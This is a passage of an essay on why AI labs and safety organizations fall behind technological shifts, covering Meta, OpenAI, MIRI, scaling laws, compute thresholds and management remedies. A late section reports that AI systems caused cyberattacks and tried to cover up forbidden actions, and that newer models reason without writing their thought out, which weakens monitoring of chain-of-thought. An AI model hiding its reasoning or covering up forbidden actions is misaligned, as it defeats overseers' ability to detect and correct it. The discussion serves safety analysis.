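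Llama 4 disappointed when Meta released it in April 2025. LeCun told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different tests and that the results were "fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Meta also postponed the largest version, Behemoth. Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) reports that senior executives blamed the team. Lack of money was not the problem, since Meta planned about $72 billion of capital spending that year.

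Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in the group and replaced its leaders. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division. LeCun, who then had to report to Wang, announced in November that he was leaving. *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025) describes Meta as turning at that time toward more powerful language models, the approach LeCun thought would never reach human-level AI.

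LeCun's doubts can't explain why Llama 4 fell behind, because he did not run the group that built it. He says the group chose safe, proven ideas, and that a company falls behind when it does this. He is describing a success trap, since Llama 3 had worked well and Llama 4 extended the same approach just as rivals were moving to reasoning training. But LeCun had lost an argument inside the company, so he is not a neutral witness.

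Meta may also have fallen behind partly because it lost knowledge. Smith notes that more than half of the original Llama paper's authors left Meta within months of its publication. They may have taken with them an understanding of how the parts of the system worked together. Or Meta may have been unlucky, since a few bad choices at the start can spoil a large, expensive training run even at a well-run laboratory. Deciding among these explanations would take a record of the experiments Meta ran after Llama 3, including any work on reasoning before OpenAI announced o1, and of why it dropped the projects it did.

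### OpenAI moved three times

OpenAI also started with games. In June 2018 it introduced a program that played the team game Dota 2, and in the same month it published its first GPT language model. The Dota program beat the world champions in April 2019, after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. Language was a small project beside a famous one, as microprocessors were at Intel. When language models improved quickly as they got larger, OpenAI moved its people and computing power to them. It later closed its robotics team, which had trained a mechanical hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube.

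The work on games was useful again when OpenAI developed methods for training models to reason. Jakub Pachocki, who had helped lead the Dota project, became chief scientist in May 2024, a few months before OpenAI released o1. The company had both experts in large-scale reinforcement learning and experts in language models.

OpenAI's view of AI seems to have helped it because it was more general than DeepMind's. DeepMind thought intelligence required acting in a world, while OpenAI thought simple methods would keep improving with more computing power, which applied to Dota, text and reasoning. Incentives also helped. OpenAI earned nothing from games, so it gave up no revenue by turning to language, and it could sell reasoning models to people already paying for ChatGPT. Kodak could likewise sell color film to its existing customers.

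However, three changes are too few to show that OpenAI had unusual foresight rather than luck. OpenAI also tried things that failed, and nobody outside the company has a full list of them with their costs. Nor did it always stay ahead. In late 2025 it declared its own code red over Gemini, and in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis ranking of coding agents.

### The scaling law that made models too large

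OpenAI's confidence in scaling also led it, and much of the field, into a costly mistake. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which its researchers published in January 2020, found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A lab could therefore train small models to predict how well a large one would perform.

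The paper also gave advice on how to use more computing power. Training requires roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens operations, so a developer with ten times as much computing power can train a larger model, use more text, or do some of both. OpenAI's researchers recommended making the model about 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as much text. Laboratories followed this advice and built enormous models but hardly increased the amount of text.

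In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a correction based on training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They concluded that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate, so with ten times more computing power, each should grow by a factor of about 3.2. This meant about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. They tested the rule by training a model, Chinchilla, with about the same computing power as Gopher.

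| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | DeepMind | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | DeepMind | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but scored 67.5 percent on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 60 percent for Gopher. It also took much less computation to run, since the computation per token depends on the number of parameters. By the new rule, OpenAI should have used GPT-3's training computation to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text.

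Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the error partly on how OpenAI had set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers normally reduce it gradually over the planned length of a run. OpenAI's researchers had used one schedule for runs of different lengths, which made short runs look worse than they should have. Tomer Porian and colleagues later disputed this explanation and traced the discrepancy to other details, such as leaving out the computation in the network's last layer, but they confirmed the new rule.

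This mistake resembles the one about the limits of optical lithography. The general form of the law was sound, but researchers mistook a number that depended on their experimental setup for a fact about the world. The error lasted for two years mainly because few organizations could afford to check it, and those that could were making impressive models anyway. Cognitive inertia is a poor explanation, because developers changed course soon after seeing the evidence. In February 2023, for example, Meta released its first Llama models, including one with 65 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. OpenAI lost little ground, since its rivals had made the same mistake.

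DeepMind, which had come late to language models, corrected OpenAI's scaling rule. It may have been less attached to the rule than OpenAI was, although it had just spent a large sum on Gopher using much the same approach.

### Was reasoning training an architectural change?

Reasoning training fits Henderson and Clark's definition of an architectural innovation fairly well. Language models, reinforcement learning and automatic checking of answers all existed before 2024. Reinforcement learning had been a short final step that made a model more helpful, but it became a main source of ability, and the model had to produce the long attempts it learned from. The teams that ran models for customers and the teams that trained them had worked fairly separately, but reasoning training requires a system that generates answers, checks them and updates the model in one loop.

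The theory predicts that established laboratories would treat the change as a minor addition and struggle with it. Llama 4's weakness on reasoning fits this prediction, but Google's record does not. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, three months after OpenAI announced o1, and reached gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad the following summer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model in January 2025 and published much of its method.

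The shift to reasoning training was probably an architectural change that did not produce the usual result. Kasper's engineers examined Canon's aligner and still missed what was new in it. With reasoning training, by contrast, much of the important knowledge was soon in public papers, and rivals could see from o1's scores that something significant had changed. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on product dates. Better evidence would be how each lab organized its teams in 2024, and whether labs with separate groups for each stage of training took longer to adapt.

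### How quickly the laggards caught up

Compared with the industrial companies, AI laboratories have recovered fast.

| Organization and product | Fell behind | Competitive again | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox, small copiers | Mid-1970s | Early 1980s | Almost 8 years |
| Nokia, touch-screen phones | 2007 | Never, sold the business | – |
| Google, chat | November 2022 | November 2025, in first place | 3 years |
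| Google, coding agents | Mid-2025 | October 2026, in second place | About 15 months |
| Meta, language models | April 2025 | November 2026, third in users' votes | About 19 months |

The dates are approximate, and "competitive" means different things in different rows. Meta's place is based on the Arena ranking, where its Muse Wonder model was just behind Google's two models, while Xerox's date marks when it had a product that could compete in the market.

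One reason for the difference is that knowledge moves easily between AI laboratories. Researchers publish their methods and often change employers, as Shazeer and Jumper did. Companies also train very different models on much the same chips, so they don't have to abandon a factory when the method changes, whereas Polaroid and Kodak had plants that could only make film. These AI transitions may also have been smaller than the change from film to digital cameras, and a larger one might do more lasting damage.

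Money also mattered, because Google and Meta could pay for a second attempt from their advertising profits. The spending now strains even Google. Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 虎嗅网, and its free cash flow was about -$9.1 billion. A lab without such a parent might have closed or sold itself after a setback like Llama 4. To show that leading one transition makes a lab more likely to miss the next, a comparison would have to include labs without such parents, as well as comparable labs that missed the earlier transition.

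Falling behind can also do harm that outlasts a quick recovery in test scores. While Google was behind on coding, many programmers built their work around Claude Code and Codex, and they may not switch to a Google model that is only as good. If the main method changes every year or two, a lab that takes 15 months to catch up may spend most of its time behind.

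## AI safety organizations and their assumptions about future AI

An AI safety organization can work from a mistaken picture of future AI for a long time, because the systems it worries about may not exist yet. A laboratory that falls behind, by contrast, soon learns it from test scores and lost customers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long based in Berkeley, California, warned about advanced AI well before most researchers took the subject seriously, and its staff have written openly about their mistakes.

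MIRI (2024) gives its own history in a strategy update. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. He later decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue goals that are good for people. It then spent years building a community of people interested in the risks from AI. Yudkowsky also introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, whose venture fund invested in the company early on.

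MIRI warned about what a very capable machine might do, whatever method produced it. It made no early prediction about deep learning or language models, so it doesn't quite fit the pattern of an organization that foresaw one AI transition and missed the next. But people who are right about a broad question may trust their views on narrower ones too much, and MIRI's record is a good place to look for examples of this.

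### Theory before machines

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) listed technical problems they thought researchers should work on before anyone built a smarter-than-human machine. They chose problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face, whether such systems were ten years away or a hundred. One was how an agent can form an accurate model of a world that contains the agent itself. Another was how it should judge the probability of a mathematical statement that it hasn't had time to prove.

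They did not think testing would be enough. They described an experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this trick in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted something like the early theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and a chess move does not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that examines the whole tree of possible moves and replies. The tree is far too large for anyone to build that player, but it would be hard to justify confidence in a practical chess program without the idea of the tree.

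In deep learning, working systems came first and theory lagged. Soares and Fallenstein knew that this often happens in science, but they argued that it would be dangerous in this case.

From 2017, MIRI put most of its effort into a more practical program. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) describes a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent, which developers use to train neural networks by repeatedly making small adjustments to their weights. MIRI wanted a method as broadly useful as gradient descent but transparent enough for people to understand and direct it. Its staff called this "blue sky" research, said they did not expect the new algorithms to classify images any time soon, and kept the technical details private.

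Two years later, MIRI gave up on it as its main project. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong.

### A wrong forecast and a long shot

Critics often describe all this as one big losing bet against neural networks, which runs together a forecast and a bet.

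Yudkowsky and MIRI's staff were wrong about parts of how AI would develop. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years. The same post also dismissed hand-written logic, which some critics say he favored. According to a colleague, he expected another kind of approach to reach milestones such as mastering Go. MIRI's staff did not expect AI to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in general science. In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought stacking more transformer layers would take it, and agreed that this intuition had been mistaken. MIRI reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected.

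MIRI thought neural networks would be too opaque to make safe, so a safer alternative to gradient descent would be extremely valuable, even if the search for one was unlikely to succeed. Supporting that search did not require thinking that neural networks would fail. If a project has a 5 percent chance of working, its failure is weak evidence that it wasn't worth trying.

It is less clear that MIRI thought at the time the attempt would probably fail. The colleague who said so was writing after it had failed. The 2018 update is more hopeful. In it, MIRI acknowledged that many such attempts are doomed but thought its own had "a shot", and that it was "very possible" it could clear up enough confusion in time. It did not expect the research to end soon. The quoted phrases could describe odds of 5 percent or 40 percent, and only a probability written down in 2018 would settle the question.

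The bet also depended on the forecast, because a slow research program is more likely to succeed when there is plenty of time. Soares lost hope partly because the work was too slow given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Someone who in 2017 expected language models to improve as fast as they did might have concluded then that the project could not finish in time.

### Does the argument hold for any method?

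MIRI's defenders say the wrong forecast never mattered much. One employee compares the situation to a game against a very strong chess program, where people can predict that the program will win but not which moves it will make. On this view, a system powerful enough to end wars or invent longevity drugs will be very hard to make safe whichever method its developers use. Neural networks are even harder to make safe, because developers grow them instead of designing them.

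This is a better defense of MIRI's warning than of its research. Its 2014 research agenda led to real mathematics, including logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. But an early contributor to this line of work now says it has little connection to aligning the systems that companies are building. Other researchers value it as the only branch of alignment where people consistently aim for deep theory, and think it may matter later. Even a correct theory, if it is meant to apply to any method of building AI, can come too late to help with the method developers use.

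Critics also dispute MIRI's warning that AI will kill everyone, saying that an argument that uses no facts about how AI works cannot support such a confident prediction. They note, for example, that today's models learn from human writing, which might give them something like human values. MIRI's staff reply that they have answered this point at length, and that behavior they predicted years ago, such as deception, has appeared in real systems.

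MIRI has changed its main strategy about five times since 2000, which suggests that it does not have cognitive inertia. In the latest change, in 2023, it put policy and communications ahead of research and began to seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders had lost hope of a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians had taken their warnings more seriously than they expected. One staff member dissented on the record, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the long run.

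MIRI's belief that alignment is extremely hard has changed much less than its strategy. The belief may be robust, or the people who hold it may be explaining away evidence against it. To find out, someone would have to ask MIRI's leaders which results from language models would make them less worried, and by how much, before those results came in.

### Byrnes expects a different method

MIRI expected AI progress to come from a method other than language models. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks most of the field is now making the opposite mistake by assuming that progress will keep coming from language models. In 2025 he estimated that more than 95 percent of people in AI alignment, safety and governance think of language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially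 every field. Many of them agree when asked directly that the method might change, but Byrnes says they answer any other question about the future as if it won't.

Byrnes's 95 percent figure is an impression, not a survey result, and it may be too high. A critic whom Byrnes might include in the 95 percent replied that his expectations did not depend much on language models reaching superintelligence.

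Byrnes argues that because people can found companies and invent sciences without help from any other intelligent being, the human brain's learning algorithm must be capable of these things. That algorithm must also be simple enough to fit in a fairly small genome, so Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered yet. In Byrnes's view, language models lack this core because they get nearly all their ability from imitating human text. Imitation quickly brings them up to what people already know, but it is unclear how they would get much further.

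If Byrnes is right, much current safety work has the wrong target. Byrnes guesses that the new method would need less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train language models in 2022, and that one gaming graphics card might be enough. The method would look unimpressive until it was almost finished, and then reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research. Tens of thousands of people around the world could build such a system, so governments that monitored only giant data centers would miss most of these people.

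One critic replies to Byrnes that weaker versions of the new method would come first, that developers would combine them with language models, and that the change would look like steady improvement. Language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but they still took years of research. Byrnes answers that the brain's essential part may do nothing impressive until it is nearly complete, and that developers already know about the parts they could easily borrow.

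Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to show that an elegant idea can stay hidden despite a large reward, and doubted that billions of dollars of effort would necessarily have produced a proof. AI produced one in November 2026. The proof is consistent with the claim that an answer can lie undiscovered for generations, but it is strong evidence against Byrnes's expectation that language models would remain research aids in the same class as search engines and programming libraries. It is weaker evidence about whether Byrnes was right that they would never start a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

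### Alexander's calculation

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that human-level AI needs a new method, and estimates how long it would take to find one. He uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about that much longer. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects a discovery of the same importance in about nine more years. For a discovery as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same rule gives sixteen years.

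He also puts a 25 percent chance on three years and five years respectively. He doesn't show how he got these figures, but they follow from a common form of the rule:

- Chance that the wait is longer than t years = age ÷ (age + t)

The rule gives a 25 percent chance that the next advance comes within a third of the last one's age, which is 3 years for the transformer and 5.3 for deep learning. It also gives a 25 percent chance that the wait is more than three times the last one's age, which is 27 years for the transformer and 48 for deep learning. Alexander's main point still holds, because a one-in-four chance of human-level AI within five years is reason enough to prepare. But the range is too wide to be much help in choosing between a two-year research project and a twenty-year one.

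The answer also depends on which past discovery one starts from. Alexander lists all four of these as landmarks but does the calculation only for the middle two.

| Last discovery that was important enough | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 25% chance of taking more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
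| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer neural network, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The formula suits someone who knows only the age, and we know more than that. Alexander points out that the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and that AI will soon add to their efforts, so he regards the formula as giving an upper bound on the wait. The formula also predicts the next important discovery, which may not be the one that human-level AI needs, a problem he doesn't discuss. It gives a 25 percent chance that the next important discovery arrives within three years. If only one such discovery in three would be sufficient for human-level AI, the chance that the next one arrives in that time and is sufficient is about 8 percent.

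Alexander then argues that the best forecast is to extrapolate current progress, even if language models eventually stall. New methods have tended to arrive when an old one could no longer turn more computing power into better results, and they allowed scaling to continue. He expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try proposals they already have, before progress resumes from where it stopped.

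Reasoning training fits this account well, because it produced much of the improvement in models as the gains from pre-training slowed. Deep learning fits less well. In the 2012 image-recognition contest that made it famous, the winning network had an error rate of about 15 percent and the runner-up about 26 percent, so anyone extrapolating from earlier winners would have been far off.

The argument is weakest on where the new proposals will come from. Alexander says leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new methods while language models keep improving, which is the success trap. OpenAI was able to move quickly to reasoning training because it already had experts in reinforcement learning. If no large laboratory has experience with the next method, the delay could be much longer than a few months, or a small group could develop it first, as Byrnes fears.

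### A forecaster who was right early

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year account of how AI might develop up to 2026, extrapolating from language models. He worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 and now leads a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

| Kokotajlo's expectation in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Companies turn large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic, 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 |
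| Companies refine existing models instead of training much larger ones, 2024 | Broadly right, as reasoning training began that year |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts, 2025 | Meta's Cicero ranked among the top 10 percent of players in an online league in 2022 |
| Useful AI assistants arrive, 2026 | Coding agents became major products in 2025 |
| Propaganda and censorship divide the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026 | Not in the form described |

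The forecasts about technology were better than those about society. Kokotajlo predicted the method especially well. He expected developers to take a model trained on text and use reinforcement learning to train it to act. His dates were, if anything, too late. The assistants in the 2026 part of the story play games with people and do some valuable work, but they don't solve famous problems in mathematics.

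Denrell and Fang found that a correct bold prediction can be a sign of poor judgment, which is a reason for caution here. But Kokotajlo made many connected predictions, not one, and someone who habitually exaggerates would have predicted that the milestones would come earlier than they did.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others published a new scenario, AI 2027. In it, AI agents are unreliable in 2025 and speed up AI research in 2026. An AI outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027, and superintelligence follows by about the end of that year. The scenario is more detailed than the 2021 scenario and further from what most experts expected. Hilary and Hsu found that managers' forecasts changed in the same two ways after a run of success.

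Kokotajlo soon revised the new dates, however. In November 2025 he said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and estimated around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. The group's review found that measured progress in 2025 was roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted. A forecaster with cognitive inertia would have been more likely to explain the shortfall away than to revise the estimate.

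By the end of 2026, thousands of AI agents were working together on research problems, and AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. These developments make the timetable of AI 2027 look less extreme than it did a year earlier, but its most important predictions are about 2027, so nobody can grade them yet. Kokotajlo's good record comes from years in which language models kept improving, with reinforcement learning added, so it is weak evidence about how Kokotajlo would respond if progress came to depend on an unrelated method.

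### How a threshold outlives its reasons

A safety organization could forecast perfectly how capable AI will be in 2030 and still not know whether its tools and rules will work on that year's systems. Its assumptions about those systems are easy to change while they are only opinions, but changing them may take another vote once legislators have written them into a legal definition.

Training-computation thresholds show how this happens. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act, which has a threshold of 10²⁵, came into force in August 2024, six weeks before OpenAI announced o1. By the time California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, companies had been selling reasoning models for a year and President Trump had revoked Biden's order. SB 53 still used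 the order's threshold of 10²⁶, as does New York's RAISE Act.

Legislators had a decent reason to keep it. A developer can work out a model's training computation before training starts, but nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists.

The European and Californian laws both count the computation used for reasoning training, but not the computation a finished model uses to answer a question. Ord has shown how a model below both laws' thresholds could match one above them by using far more computation per answer. Adding this computation to the total might seem like a simple fix.

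Including the computation used to run a model would make almost no difference to the total. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. At 6 × parameters × tokens, training takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. Producing one token takes about 2 × parameters, or 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so a short, 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴. If 10,000 copies of the model work on one problem and each produces a million tokens, together they use 2 × 10²¹ operations. That is ten million times as many as the short answer but only a three-thousandth of the training computation. Yet the team of agents might be able to do things that no short answer would suggest.

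A regulator could instead test what a system can do when given a great deal of computation, or could attach duties to companies. SB 53 partly takes the second approach by placing its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but only if they have also trained a model above the threshold. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without new legislation.

### When models stop showing their reasoning

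Reasoning training also produced models that wrote out their work at length. Safety researchers came to depend on this text, which people or other AI systems could check for signs of deception or rule-breaking. Such checks work only while a model has to write down the reasoning that would reveal this behavior.

In 2026 it became less safe to assume that AI models would reason in writing that people could monitor. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

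One AI transition thus gave safety teams a useful tool, and further progress weakened it within about two years, even without a new paradigm. Researchers had warned in 2025 that the tool might not last, so better foresight would not have helped much. The problem was that they had no replacement ready.

### Interpretability teams change their bet

The replacement may come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to understand completely how models work, by breaking a network down into components that people can understand and describing how those components interact to produce behavior. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

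Lindsey gives several reasons to inspect a model's internal activity directly. Monitors need to do so if the model's written reasoning no longer reveals enough. AI systems, including Claude, have also caused real incidents, such as cyberattacks on people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though they are not reliable enough to be its main defense.

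Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe the team's move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" toward practical problems where it has an advantage and can measure progress by experiment. Earlier that year the team had published disappointing results from applying sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding a network's components, to practical tasks.

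Both teams gave less priority to the aim on which they had built their reputations, which organizations with cognitive inertia avoid doing. They also explained their reasons publicly, so others can check them. But they moved from distant, uncertain returns to nearer, more certain ones, as firms in a success trap do. Incentives may have contributed too, since Anthropic needs monitors for models it already sells. The amount of long-term work that remains would help show which explanation is better. Lindsey says the team still does basic research on how models think and generalize, but the share of its people and computing power that goes to this research would be more informative.

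It may matter more that two leading teams made much the same change within about a year. If they are right, useful monitors will arrive sooner, but if a later method requires the deeper understanding they had been pursuing, fewer people will have the skills to provide it. That is one argument for funding minority approaches. MIRI chose work that was supposed to suit any future method, and ran out of time. Anthropic's team is taking nearly the opposite risk, because a monitor that translates the internal activity of today's language models may not work on whatever replaces them.

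## Organizational remedies and the evidence for them

Funding minority approaches is one of several remedies for missing a transition, and each suits a particular cause. A devil's advocate might weaken a manager's mistaken belief, but won't help a manager who knows that the new product is better and would lose a bonus by launching it. Most of the evidence comes from studies of newspapers, lens makers and small groups in laboratories, so applying it to AI takes some care.

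### Separate units with shared leaders

The usual advice for a success trap, and for fear of cannibalization, is to set up a separate unit for the new approach. The unit has its own staff, targets and ways of working, so its people don't have to justify their work every quarter against a product that earns far more. But its head reports to the same senior managers as the established business, and they can give the unit money, skilled people and customers. Management researchers call such a company ambidextrous.

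*The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) compared this structure with three others across 35 attempts at breakthrough innovations by 15 business units in nine industries.

| Structure | Attempts | Share that reached their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the ordinary departments | 7 | 25% |
| Team drawn from several departments, outside the usual hierarchy | 9 | 0% |
| Independent unit without links to senior management | 4 | 0% |
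| Separate unit with shared senior leaders | 15 | Over 90% |

Eight projects began under one of the first three structures and then became separate units with shared leaders. Seven of them did substantially better afterwards. Three projects moved the other way, and two of those did substantially worse.

USA Today tried both kinds of separate unit. In 1995 its publisher, Tom Curley, had a manager, Lorraine Cichowski, set up an online news service. She hired people from outside and put them on a different floor. Cichowski belonged to Curley's executive team, but its other members saw her service as a competitor and had little reason to help it, so it ran short of cash and lost talented staff. In 2000 Curley replaced her and changed the management above the unit, but kept it separate. The heads of print, online and television began to meet every day to share stories. Curley replaced separate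 targets with a common bonus for growth in all three businesses and let go several executives who did not support the plan. Cichowski's seat on the executive team had not been enough to get the other executives to cooperate while they stood to lose by it.

In 1991 the contact-lens maker Ciba Vision started six breakthrough projects in separate units and paid for them by canceling dozens of small projects that would have improved its conventional lenses. All six project leaders reported to one vice president, who knew the old business well and settled conflicts with it. Sales rose from about $300 million to over $1 billion in ten years, though the same decision would look reckless if the six projects had failed.

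The success rates in the table are probably too favorable. Companies chose the structures themselves, and a project that senior managers already believed in was more likely to get both its own unit and their attention. O'Reilly and Tushman also counted some projects as successful because the company applied what it had learned from them, regardless of what those projects earned. A quarter of seven is not a whole number, so the figures may count projects that changed structure differently.

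They also found that ordinary departments did as well as separate units when the new product directly replaced an existing one. This exception matters for AI because a laboratory's new reasoning model usually replaces the model it already sells. The 90 percent figure may therefore have little to do with this kind of transition. In Igami's model of the disk-drive industry, complete independence would have made incumbents adopt new drives sooner. But all four fully independent units in O'Reilly and Tushman's sample failed. Independence removes one reason to delay adoption but also cuts the unit off from the parent's resources.

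### Do ambidextrous firms perform better?

The meta-analysis *Organizational ambidexterity and performance* (Junni, Sarala and colleagues, 2013) found that ambidexterity and performance tend to go together, but that the strength of the link depends heavily on the industry and on how researchers measure it. *Learning Organizational Ambidexterity* (Kerry and DeSimone, 2019) reports the corrected overall correlation from that analysis as only 0.06. If both qualities follow a bell curve, about 52 percent of the more ambidextrous half of firms would perform better than the median firm, compared with 48 percent of the other half.

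*Exploration, Exploitation, Ambidexterity, and Firm Performance* (2014), a meta-analysis of 117 studies covering more than 21,000 firms, reports strong effects instead. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers measure ambidexterity. Some rate a firm's exploration and exploitation and take the difference, so a firm that scores 2 out of 10 on both looks as well balanced as one that scores 9 on both. Others add the ratings, so a firm with 1 and 9 looks the same as one with 5 and 5. Kerry and DeSimone argue that such measures miss how the two activities support each other. Across 50 studies, they found that what exploration and exploitation had in common explained more of the variation in performance than either did separately. That could mean that the two reinforce each other, or just that well-run firms are good at both.

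Surveys may also exaggerate the benefit. Junni and colleagues found stronger effects in studies that relied on opinions of performance and in those that measured everything at one time. Managers may well rate their firm highly on everything when it is having a good year.

The remedy is meant to help a firm survive the next change, so its long-term effects matter most. *Managing the tensions between exploration and exploitation* (Mathias, Mckenny and Crook, 2018) combined 52 studies and found a weaker link with long-term performance than with short-term performance. This is discouraging but not decisive, because almost anything a firm does today predicts its results next year better than its results in ten years.

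*Structural and contextual approaches to ambidexterity* (Fourné, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2019) uses 114 studies of 33,492 organizations to examine the effect of separate units. Separation helped firms of all sizes balance exploration and exploitation, especially in high-technology settings, but service firms did better without it. An AI laboratory could count as either a high-technology firm or a service firm. A firm can also balance exploration and exploitation well but still explore the wrong things.

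### Money without new habits

Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of newspapers and the internet helps explain why a company can spend heavily on a new technology and still fail. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* summarizes the argument. Gilbert distinguished resource rigidity, in which a firm doesn't change what it spends money on, from routine rigidity, in which it doesn't change how it uses the money. Managers who see a change as a threat fund a response, but they also cling more tightly to familiar ways of working. A newspaper might pay for a website and then use it to reproduce the printed paper. Gilbert's remedy was a separate unit, whose staff can treat the change as an opportunity because the parent company, seeing a threat, has already funded them.

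Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and colleagues repeated the research with case studies of German booksellers and European mobile telecom companies. Their findings only partly matched the original ones. Fear of loss led managers to invest only when they felt they had moderate control over the situation. The prospect of gain could also lead them to invest if they felt in control, so a company does not have to frighten its managers into investing. The new cases did support setting up separate ventures, which developed their own identity and experimented more freely.

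One engineer said that Google stayed preoccupied with protecting search after ChatGPT prompted its "code red". If so, the company's response resembles Gilbert's pattern. A new unit with no responsibility for search might have turned to coding sooner, but it might also have competed with the rest of Google for chips. Google did the opposite and merged its two AI laboratories.

Meta came closer to trying the remedy when it created a new AI division in 2025. Meta's models have since recovered, but the company changed its leaders, structure and spending at the same time, so nobody can say how much the new structure contributed.

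### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Separate units do little to correct a mistaken belief that everyone shares. One remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favored plan regardless of their own opinion. In a related method, dialectical inquiry, one group builds a second plan on opposite assumptions and debates it with supporters of the first.

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites two reviews, including Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, for the conclusion that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improve group decisions. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from five decades and found more mixed results. Experiments favor devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly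 used students and had no real leaders for participants to please. The case and field studies involved real managers but had no comparison group, so it is hard to know what the managers would have decided without either method.

An assigned devil's advocate may be a poor substitute for someone who sincerely disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Participants saw arguments that the researchers had written but attributed to other people. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some versions, a third argued for a high award and was presented either as sincere or as a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter. The third person's words were the same in both cases, so any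 difference in the participants' thinking had to come from what they believed about the speaker.

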